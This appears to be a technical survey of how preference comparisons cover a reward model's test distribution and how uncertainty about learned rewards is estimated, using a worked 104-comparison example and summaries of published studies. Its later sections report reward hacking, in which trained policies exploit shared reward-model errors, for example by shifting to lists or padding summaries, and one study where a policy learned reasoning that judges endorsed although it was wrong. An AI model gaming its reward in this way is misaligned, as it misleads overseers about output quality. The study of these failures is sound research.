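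$$\big|\text{error in the gap between } i \text{ and } j\big|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{R_{ij}\log m}+\frac{(\log m)^2}{\lambda_2(L)},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance, $L$ now contains counts of comparisons instead of shares, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The first term belongs to the pair and the second to the whole graph. Earlier bounds of this kind needed the comparisons to be spread fairly evenly over the items, or needed conditions that are hard to check for a given graph, and this one does not. It is tight up to logarithmic factors for some families of graphs.

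### Features and the 104 comparisons

For language models the graph is mostly disconnected fragments, so coverage has to come from shared features. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(x,y)$ and the features average zero over the test responses to each prompt. The connectivity degree is then the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_P\,\Sigma_Q^{-1/2},\qquad \Sigma_P=\mathbb E_{\tilde P}\big[(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'))(\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'))^\top\big],$$

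where $\Sigma_Q$ is the covariance of the features over the test responses. $\Sigma_P$ is the covariance of feature differences, which records how much the two responses in a training pair differ in each feature, and which features differ together.

Imagine a model with two features, the number of correct facts in a response and its length. Raters make 104 comparisons. In 100 of them the responses differ by one unit in facts and not at all in length, and in the other 4 they differ by one unit in length only. If each feature has a variance of 1 on the test responses and the two are uncorrelated, then

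$$\Sigma_P=\begin{pmatrix}100/104&0\\0&4/104\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the smallest eigenvalue is 4/104, about 0.04. It belongs to length.

When a response is three units longer than its rival and has the same facts, the model's score gap is three times the fitted weight on length, which is estimated from four answers. If three of the four raters preferred the longer response, the weight is $\log(3/1)\approx1.10$ and the gap is 3.3. If one of those three had answered differently, the weight and the gap would both be zero. If all four had agreed, no finite weight would fit best. For a response with three more facts and the same length, the gap is 2.98 if 73 of 100 raters preferred more facts, and one changed answer moves it by only 0.15. If the true weight of each feature is 1, the chance that the fitted weight is zero or negative is 29% for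 length and less than one in 100,000 for facts.

More comparisons of the same kind would help, even though they would not change the connectivity degree. With 104,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the smallest eigenvalue is still 0.04, but 4,000 answers now provide information about length. The connectivity degree measures how the comparisons are distributed, and a separate term in the error bound accounts for how many there are.

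Even if every feature varies, the comparisons may not determine every weight. If the response with one more fact is also one unit longer in every pair, $\Sigma_P$ has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The comparisons then determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, so the model has no basis for scoring a long response with few facts.

### From connectivity to error and accuracy

Pukdee and colleagues' main theorem bounds the error in reward gaps on pairs of test responses. It assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with true reward $r^*$, that $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal H$, and that no score exceeds $B$ in size. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a model $\hat r$ fitted to $n$ comparisons satisfies

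$$\mathbb E_{Q}\big[(\Delta\hat r-\Delta r^*)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}}\cdot\frac1{c_B}\left(\hat{\mathfrak R}_S+M_B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model class can fit random labels on the training pairs, and $M_B=\log(1+e^{2B})$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. The expression in large parentheses bounds how far the fitted model's loss can exceed the best achievable loss. Dividing by $c_B$ converts this into a bound on the error in the training gaps, and dividing by $\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}$ then gives a bound on the test error. If the complexity term shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, as it typically does, offsetting a tenfold drop in connectivity takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

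The constant $c_B=\sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))$ is the least curvature the loss can have. It is about 0.1 when scores lie between −1 and 1, and about 0.00005 when they lie between −5 and 5. The bound is therefore very loose when scores range widely. Raters almost always agree when the gap between two scores is large, so their answers reveal little about its exact size.

If $\mathcal H$ does not contain the true reward, the general version of the theorem adds two terms. One is the test error of the best reward function in the class. The other is the squared mismatch in predicted preference rates on the training pairs, again divided by $\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}$. A systematic error that is small on the training pairs can therefore become large on the test.

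An error in a gap does no harm to a ranking unless it is larger than the gap itself. This is where the *margin* matters, meaning the size of the true reward gap between two responses. Pukdee and colleagues define accuracy as the share of test pairs that the model orders as $r^*$ does, and prove that

$$\mathrm{Acc}_Q(\hat r)\;\ge\;\sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr_Q\big(|\Delta r^*|\ge k\big)-\frac{D\cdot\mathrm{Comp}}{k^2\,\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}}\right],$$

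where $\mathrm{Comp}$ is the complexity expression from the error bound and $D$ is a constant. The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$. The second limits the share whose gap is wrong by $k$ or more.

Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1, 60% have a margin of at least 2, and $D\cdot\mathrm{Comp}/\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}$ is 0.2. Choosing $k=1$ guarantees 70% accuracy, and $k=2$ guarantees 55%. If the connectivity $\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}$ falls to a quarter of its value, the guarantees become 10% and 40%, both worse than guessing. In practice, nobody knows $D$ or can observe the true margins, so the theorem shows whether each factor raises or lowers the guarantee but does not certify a particular reward model.

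### Easy negatives, hard negatives and best-of-N pairs

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 items that served as both prompts and responses, with a known reward $r^*$ between −1 and 1 computed by a two-layer neural network. They drew the rejected response with probability proportional to $\exp(\alpha\,r^*)$ and adjusted the distribution of preferred responses so that the Bradley-Terry target was always $r^*$. A negative $\alpha$ gives easy negatives, mostly low-scoring responses, and a positive $\alpha$ gives hard negatives, which score nearly as well as the best. They measured accuracy with all pairs weighted equally.

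The connectivity degree peaked at about 4.0 for $\alpha=-0.5$. It fell to 0.03 for the easiest negatives ($\alpha=-16$) and to 0.006 for the hardest ($\alpha=16$). Both extremes are low because the construction keeps the target fixed, which forces preferred and rejected responses to come from nearly the same part of the range. A strong tilt therefore leaves the rest of the range almost uncompared.

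Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case definition, under which low connectivity means that some reward functions are hard to learn, though perhaps not the true one. That would explain good accuracy at low connectivity, which is the opposite of what they saw. The connectivity measurements are also rough at extreme values of $\alpha$. For a neural network, the search for the worst $f$ and $g$ uses gradient descent, and an incomplete search can only overstate connectivity. Repeated searches varied by at most about 10% for $\alpha$ between −4 and 4, but by 44% at $\alpha=16$ and 96% at $\alpha=-16$.

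Two more experiments separated the effects of margin and connectivity. In one, the researchers replaced the reward with evenly spaced ranks, which kept the order but widened the smallest gaps. Accuracy rose substantially with few comparisons, mostly on the pairs that had been closest, and the gain shrank as comparisons were added. In the other, they multiplied the reward by a factor $\beta$ and searched for the distribution of rejected responses that maximized connectivity. The search raised connectivity at every $\beta$, but accuracy improved only when $\beta$ was large. When $\beta$ is small, raters' choices are nearly random, so distributing the comparisons better does not help much. The search also used the true reward, which a real project would not have.

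Best-of-N sampling, a common way of building preference data, creates a tradeoff between margin and connectivity. A language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with another response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive what a Bradley-Terry model learns when the rejected response is an independent draw from the same language model. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the language model's responses that score no higher than $y$. If each response is rare, the learned reward gap between $y$ and $y'$ is about $(N-1)\log\big(F(y)/F(y')\big)$. For responses at the 90th and 45th percentiles, the better one wins 67% of the recorded comparisons between them when $N=2$ and 99% when $N=8$.

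Wider margins make the order easier to learn, but nearly every pair now contains one of the best responses. As $N$ grows, the comparison graph approaches a star centered on the best response. If the rejected response is the worst of another $N$ draws, the graph approaches a single edge between the best and worst responses, which leaves the reward of every response in between undetermined.

In the synthetic world, larger $N$ was better with few comparisons. With 8,192 or more comparisons, $N=2$ matched or beat larger values, and at 131,072 it beat $N=8$ by up to 10 percentage points. This crossover did not appear on real prompts from UltraFeedback with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. There, 2,048 comparisons with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N=2$, though the $N=2$ set needed half as many generated responses. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less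 because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all possible responses.

### Four datasets and one test

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity in the experiment described earlier, which evaluated reward models trained on different public datasets on the same UltraFeedback test. Each model was a weighted sum of frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct features. Annotators judged the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness, while the preferences in SHP come from votes on Reddit answers. The margins are from the learned rewards.

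| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two safety-oriented datasets have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, despite large margins. SHP has the highest connectivity, but accuracy is almost four points higher on UltraFeedback, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to UltraFeedback's larger margins. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy is no lower, though the 0.8-point difference is close to the noise across five runs.

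A comparison of four datasets cannot establish that connectivity caused these differences. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which also trains and tests reward models on different datasets, notes that such datasets differ in prompts, response source and style, and labeling policy all at once, so a drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to any one factor. For example, SHP's votes reflect a different judgment from an annotator's ruling on harmlessness, and the connectivity degree does not measure that difference.

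The absolute values are also puzzling. For this test, Pukdee and colleagues used a version of the connectivity degree whose denominator is the average squared disagreement on the test pairs. That version equals 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback scores 0.0009 against its own test set. Sampling error among 4,096 features lowers the smallest eigenvalue, but the researchers do not say whether it accounts for so large a gap. The values are therefore useful for ranking datasets measured in the same way, but no threshold separates adequate values from inadequate ones.

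### Covering a particular policy

Theorists who study optimization usually start from the policy instead. They use a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the policy produces some behaviors than the data do. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it as an average density ratio,

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right],$$

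where $\mu(y\mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the policy that generated the data. Other authors take the largest ratio instead of the average. The coefficient is 1 when the policy matches the data, and larger values mean worse coverage, the reverse of the connectivity degree. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and 99% of the data are the brief one and 1% the detailed one. A policy that gives each half the time has a coefficient of about 25. One that always gives the detailed answer has a coefficient of 100, and if the data had no detailed answers it would be infinite.

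The ratios multiply over the steps of a long behavior. If a policy makes each word of a 200-word passage 10% more likely than it is in the data, the whole passage becomes about 190 million times as likely. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) construct control tasks in which the ratio at any single step is at most $C$ but the ratio for a trajectory of $H$ steps is $C^H$. They also prove that good coverage of individual steps is not enough when raters judge only complete trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

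Zhan and colleagues' own coefficient takes account of what the reward model can learn from one response about another. Write

$$e_r(x,y,y')=\big[r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]$$

for the amount by which a candidate reward $r$ understates the true gap between two responses. In the notation for prompts and responses that *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses, the coefficient is

$$C_{\mathcal R}(\pi,\pi')=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[e_r(x,y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[e_r(x,y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

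The numerator is the error in the policy's average advantage over a baseline $\pi'$, and the denominator is the typical error on the training pairs. The baseline is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The coefficient is zero if the policy is the baseline.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the coefficient is at most $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_P^{-1}v}$, where $v$ is the average feature difference between policy and baseline. It equals this bound if the weights are unrestricted. In the example of 104 comparisons, the coefficient is 3.1 for a policy whose responses have three more facts than the baseline's, and 15.3 for one whose responses are three units longer.

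If no response in the data had that many facts, the density ratio for the first policy would be infinite, even though the comparisons determine its score quite well. The density ratio is usually larger than Zhan and colleagues' coefficient. They prove that when the baseline is the distribution of one of the two responses in each pair, the coefficient never exceeds the square root of the largest density ratio. The coefficient can equal that limit if $\mathcal R$ contains every possible function, because the rewards of other responses then don't constrain the reward of an unseen one. For linear rewards, it is often far smaller.

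Their inequality assumes, however, that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. In the example with only A–B and C–D compared, a policy that always gives C has a density ratio of 4, because C makes up a quarter of the data and the ratio does not depend on what C was compared with. But no comparison links C to A or B, so the denominator of Zhan and colleagues' coefficient can be zero while the numerator is not, which makes the coefficient infinite.

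This measure of coverage also ignores how much worse one option is than another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, describe a choice between one best option and several slightly worse ones. A policy that always takes one of the worse options loses almost nothing, yet its coverage of the best policy is infinitely bad.

### Features, reward class and test distribution

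All of these numbers depend on more than the dataset. The feature-based measures do not reflect differences between responses that the features leave out. For example, if a sarcastic answer and a sincere one have the same features, every linear reward gives them the same score, and the smallest eigenvalue is unaffected by how often the policy produces sarcastic answers.

The class of reward functions matters for a similar reason. Enlarging $\mathcal H$ adds candidates for the worst pair $f$ and $g$, so the connectivity degree can only stay the same or fall. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest the linear version as a check on a large network that takes little compute, because if coverage is poor for linear rewards, it is no better for any class that includes them. Good coverage for linear rewards doesn't guarantee good coverage for the network, since a network that also adjusts its features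 in training can represent reward functions that agree on every training pair and differ elsewhere in ways no weighted sum of fixed features could.

Someone also has to guess the test distribution. Suppose that, in the example of 104 comparisons, an optimized policy writes answers whose lengths vary five times as widely as expected. The test variance of length rises from 1 to 25, and the connectivity degree drops from 0.04 to 0.0015, even though the data haven't changed. Density ratios have the same problem. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the version theorems use most can't be computed exactly from the data, because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown. An engineer can compute a ratio for a policy they already have, but only if they know the probabilities of the recorded responses. Those probabilities are usually unknown for text from people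 or a mixture of models.

The covariance of feature differences also does not depend on the answers. Raters who chose at random would produce the same $\Sigma_P$ as careful ones. A pair with a reward gap of 5 counts as much as one with the same feature differences and a gap of zero. Raters would choose the better response in the first pair 99.3% of the time, so their answer would carry about one thirty-eighth as much information about the size of the gap. Weighting each pair by this information gives a matrix that depends on the current reward model. For a linear reward, the inverse of that matrix approximates the posterior variance, which gives a separate uncertainty for each unjudged response.

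## Estimating the model's uncertainty about unjudged behavior

Two responses can have the same score even though the comparisons support one score far better than the other. In the example of 104 comparisons, 100 answers support a score that depends on the number of facts, and only 4 support one that depends on length. An uncertainty-aware reward model outputs a second number, $u(x,y)$, which should be larger for the poorly supported score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of such models, combines the score $r$ and the uncertainty $u$ into an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$, where $\beta$ sets the width.

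The second number should measure epistemic uncertainty. Some reward models learn to output a variance along with each score, but that variance describes noise in the preferences.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble consists of $K$ reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Its score is the members' average, $\bar r$, and its uncertainty is their standard deviation:

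$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

Disagreement within an ensemble can indicate uncertainty because training changes only what the comparisons constrain. When length never differs within a pair, each member of a linear ensemble keeps its starting weight on length, so the members disagree about how to score a longer response. If the comparisons determine a weight well, all members arrive at nearly the same value. The size of the disagreement in an unconstrained direction depends on how widely the engineer spread the starting weights, so it has no natural scale. Some researchers vary the members further by training each on a different random resample of the comparisons.

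Training many full models is expensive, so most ensembles share one pretrained language model. *RewardUQ* trains 20 small networks, called heads, on the features of one frozen model, so the heads cannot disagree about a property those features leave out. Its other ensemble has 8 adapters trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model's layers. Each adapter can change the features as well as the final score. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles withstood optimization better than ensembles of linear heads.

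Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with only one trained model. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units during training, and engineers normally disable it afterward. For Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, score the same response, say, 20 times with different random units switched off, and take the standard deviation of the scores. *RewardUQ* applies this to a policy trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward for a response is then proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy.

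The spread of predictions under dropout need not reflect the amount of data. In a linear model that drops each feature with probability $p$ and rescales the rest, a feature with weight $w$ contributes a standard deviation of $|w|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ per unit of the feature. If the weights on facts and length are both 1 and $p$ is 0.1, this is 0.33 for both features, although one has 25 times as many comparisons as the other. Deep networks are more complicated, but *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) also cites studies in which dropout approximated the uncertainty poorly.

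### Centering the scores

Ensemble members can appear to disagree even when their predictions are the same. Comparisons don't determine the constant added to every score for a prompt, so one member may score two responses 2 and 1 while another scores them 102 and 101. Both members predict the same preference between the responses, yet their scores for each response have a standard deviation of about 71. Taking the lowest score for each response as a precaution would just reproduce the first member's scores.

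Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a small penalty to the training loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2.$$

This pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero, so both members in the example would give 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* uses the same term for its ensembles and calls it a crucial, often overlooked step.

The penalty acts only on training pairs, so the members' constants can drift apart again on new prompts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that such constants inflate the measured disagreement without affecting which response has the highest average score. An engineer can remove them by subtracting each member's average score over the candidate responses to a prompt, or by measuring disagreement about reward gaps instead of scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards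 Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their raw scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely.

### The Laplace approximation and the 104 comparisons

The Laplace approximation obtains uncertainty from the shape of the loss around one fitted model. Take a linear head $r(x,y)=\theta^\top z(x,y)$, where $z$ is the list of features, and assume before seeing any data that each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The comparisons narrow this distribution, but the exact result has no simple formula. The method therefore finds the most probable weights, measures how sharply the log-probability curves there, and substitutes a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. The curvature is

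$$H=\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\lambda I,\qquad w_i=\sigma(\Delta r_i)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta r_i)\big),$$

where $\Delta r_i$ is the fitted reward gap in comparison $i$. The uncertainty of a score is then

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z(x,y)^\top H^{-1}z(x,y)}.$$

The sum contains the same feature differences as $\Sigma_P$, but it weights each comparison by $w_i$, which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the model gives both options equal probability.

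For the 104 comparisons, with every $w_i$ at 1/4 and a prior precision $\lambda$ of 1,

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}100/4+1&0\\0&4/4+1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}26&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The standard deviations are $1/\sqrt{26}\approx0.20$ per fact and $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ per unit of length. Both were 1 before any data, so four comparisons have reduced the uncertainty about length by less than a third.

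Suppose, as before, that 73 of the 100 raters preferred more facts and 3 of the 4 preferred the longer response. The most probable weights are then 0.95 and 0.51, and using the exact values of $w_i$ changes the standard deviations only slightly, to 0.22 and 0.72. A response with three more facts than the other scores 2.8 points higher, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Within two standard deviations, the chance that a rater prefers it ranges from 82% to 98%. A response that is three units longer scores 1.5 points higher, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the chance ranges from 6% to 99.7%.

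Two scores can each be very uncertain even when their difference is well known. If one response has five facts and another has four, and both have a length of 10, each score has a standard deviation of about 7.1, nearly all of it from length. Because the lengths are equal, they cancel in the difference, which has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The relevant uncertainty for a comparison is this standard deviation of the difference, $\sqrt{(z-z')^\top H^{-1}(z-z')}$. *RewardUQ* instead builds an interval for each score and counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap, so it could count this pair as uncertain.

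The formula also detects features that always vary together. If one response in every pair has one more fact and is also one unit longer, the standard deviation for length alone stays at about 0.71 per unit, whether there are 104 comparisons or 104,000.

Applying this to every parameter of a language model is impossible in practice, because the number of entries in $H$ is the square of the number of parameters, or about $5\times10^{19}$ for a model with 7 billion. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore computes $H$ only for the final layer, which has about 512 parameters in the small language model used there. The rest of the network is treated as fixed, so the result does not include uncertainty about the features.

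*RewardUQ* simplifies further by setting every $w_i$ to 1, which lets an engineer update $H$ without revisiting old comparisons. In the example, this gives 0.10 and 0.45 instead of 0.20 and 0.71. Length is still the less certain feature, but $u$ is no longer a proper standard deviation, and the engineer has to choose $\beta$ by trial on held-out data.

Zhou and Biyik compared an ensemble, dropout, the Laplace approximation and two other methods, one of them their own, on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task and preferences generated from a known reward. Their method restricts the network's parameters to a 200-dimensional subspace and uses an extended Kalman filter to update a normal distribution over that subspace after each answer. It predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the alternatives and trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five. On a walking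 task, it also had the lowest calibration error, although the ensemble had a slightly better Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities). Policies trained on the learned rewards performed similarly across all the methods. Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the filter would work for reward models the size of a large language model.

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

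*RewardUQ* compares heads, LoRA adapters, dropout and the Bayesian linear head on language models. Some of the starting models were generic Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. LoRA and dropout take more compute to run, so the researchers used them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), a Skywork collection (77,000) and the preference data for Tulu 3 (273,000), and tested on RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

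The researchers sorted the test predictions by whether they were correct and whether they were confident. The confident-true rate is the share of all test pairs that the model ranks correctly with non-overlapping intervals, and the confident-false rate is the share it ranks incorrectly with non-overlapping intervals. Their ranking score rewards the first and penalizes the second:

$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{a+0.2(1-a)}-\frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-a)+0.2a},$$

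where $a$ is the accuracy. Suppose two models both have 80% accuracy. One is confident about 60% of all pairs and right, and confident about 5% and wrong, so it scores 0.58. The other has rates of 70% and 12% and scores 0.50, because its extra confident errors cost more than its extra confident successes gain.

*RewardUQ* also measures calibration. A model is well calibrated if raters agree with its 80% predictions about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error groups predictions of similar probability, finds the difference between each group's average prediction and its observed rate, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. A second measure does the same for the ends of the intervals, but counts an error only when the observed rate lies outside the interval. Wide intervals make this error zero without being useful, so it should be reported with the confident-true rate.

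No method was best in every setting. Model size and the choice of starting model had the largest effects. Starting from a model already trained as a reward model raised accuracy and the confident-true rate, especially for the linear head and the ensemble of heads, which depend on frozen features. These two methods did worse than LoRA and dropout when started from generic models. The linear head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The confident-false rate improved more slowly with size than the confident-true rate did. Calibration error was usually below 0.10 for every method.

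The researchers deliberately did not use the estimates in reinforcement learning. RewardBench differs from the training data, but nobody had optimized its responses against the tested reward models. The study therefore indicates which starting models give useful estimates on ordinary responses, but not how well $u$ predicts errors on the responses a policy finds while raising its score.

Other work on calibration has similar limits. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a language model to predict a distribution over quality ratings and reduced calibration error on RewardBench from 26.7% for an untrained 32-billion-parameter baseline to 5.2%. *WildReward* (2026) fitted two numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that $\sigma(a\,\Delta r+b)$ matched the observed accuracy on half of the RM-Bench test pairs, then measured a calibration error of 2.8% on the other half. Both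 halves came from the same source, so the result may not hold for other responses.

A low average calibration error can also hide a region where the model is poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 96% of test pairs, but on the remaining 4%, which differ only in length, it predicts an 82% preference for one response where raters split evenly. Even if those pairs are grouped separately when calculating the error, the total is only 1.3%.

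### Reward models that agree on test data

The most thorough test of ensembles under optimization is still the 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, although its models are small by current standards. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

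The 25 reward models were nearly interchangeable on held-out data like the training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when one of them was used to choose the best of 64 summaries. The chosen summary scored 2.21 points above an average one under the reward model that chose it, 1.96 under others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 1.68 under those from other pretraining runs. Two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different runs. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

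The reward models sharing a pretraining run thus overrated many of the same summaries. Varying only the fine-tuning seed in an ensemble does not reveal these shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared such ensembles with ones whose five members had separate pretraining runs, judging the results with a larger reward model, the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. On the Reddit task, selecting the best of 64 summaries with a single reward model beat the starting policy on 85.3% of prompts. An ensemble sharing a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate runs raised it to 90.0%. Averaging the members' scores worked about as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average.

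Reinforcement learning exposed larger differences. The table gives the judge's average reward on the assistant task when the smallest reward models guided training.

| Weight of the KL penalty | One reward model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With one reward model, quality falls as soon as the penalty drops below 0.1. With several reward models from separate pretraining runs, quality rises at first but still falls at the weakest penalty. The researchers call this decline *reward hacking*, meaning that the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. The first judge, T5-XXL, had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could make the same mistakes. A second judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not seen those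 comparisons, found more reward hacking.

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' outputs. On the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but about 50% of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, while news summaries became short and left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these changes to some degree, so averaging their scores did not help.

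The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization can push a policy into a region where all ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers expect dropout to have the same weakness because it does not account for distance from the data.

### Errors that all members share

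Afrin and Shihab put this into equations. Suppose that each member's error on a response is $c+v_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ members and $v_j$ is independent for each. If $D$ is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(v).$$

The members' disagreement does not include the error they have in common. If this common error $c$ has a variance of 4 and each member's own error $v$ has a variance of 0.1, five members typically disagree by about 0.3, but their average is off by about 2. The average of a hundred members would be off by just as much.

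No calculation on the members' scores can recover the error they share. If every member scores a response 3, its true quality may be 3 with no error, or 1 with a shared error of 2. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that finding shared errors requires outside evidence or a further assumption. Banerjee and colleagues' theory of using reward variance to restrain a policy makes such an assumption by treating every score as the true reward plus independent noise with mean zero.

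*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why ensembles help. If an average of reward models is close to the gold reward on the reference policy's responses, gains from optimizing the average carry over to the gold reward. The average converges as the number of training runs grows, but it still includes any error the runs have in common.

Afrin and Shihab recently found the same benefit and limit as Eisenstein and colleagues. They had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Choosing by the average of all five scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using a typical single model, although 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. The language model that wrote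 the answers was very weak, so these figures provide little evidence about larger systems.

In another of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models made such similar errors that they were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. That figure may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all four models.

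*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy using rewards from several language models that judged its solutions. Rewards rose more smoothly than with one judge, but in long runs the policy learned patterns of reasoning that most judges endorsed even though the solutions were wrong. The ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on math problems fell.

Ensemble disagreement also differs from distance to the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compares three policies trained with different penalties for leaving the reference policy. The policy whose responses were on average closest to the center of the reward models' training data had the highest ensemble disagreement, and the one furthest away had the lowest. With only three policies, a given ordering occurs by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that the two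 measures move in opposite directions, but it is a reason not to substitute one for the other.

Low disagreement among ensemble members shows that the score depends little on whatever differs between them, such as the seed of the final layer, but not that the score is right. High disagreement between centered scores is more informative, because members that give very different gaps for the same pair cannot all be right.

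Similarly, a small Laplace uncertainty means that other weights would fit the comparisons much worse, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. In the example, a response with fifty more facts than its rival leads by 47 points, with a standard deviation of 11. The standard deviation is small relative to the lead because a weighted sum counts the fiftieth fact as much as the first, an assumption that no comparison tested.

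### Checking an estimate on shifted data

To test whether small values of $u$ go with small errors, an engineer needs outside judgments of the kind of behavior the model will have to score. The engineer can optimize against the reward model, by best-of-n selection or a short training run, and have raters compare pairs of the resulting responses. Sorting these pairs by the uncertainty of the reward gap then shows whether predictions are more reliable where $u$ is small. Suppose the model predicts the raters' choice with 90% confidence on average in the 200 least uncertain pairs, but raters agree with it on only 65%. The standard error of that rate is about 3 points, so chance does not explain the 25-point gap, and the uncertainty estimate is too low for these pairs.

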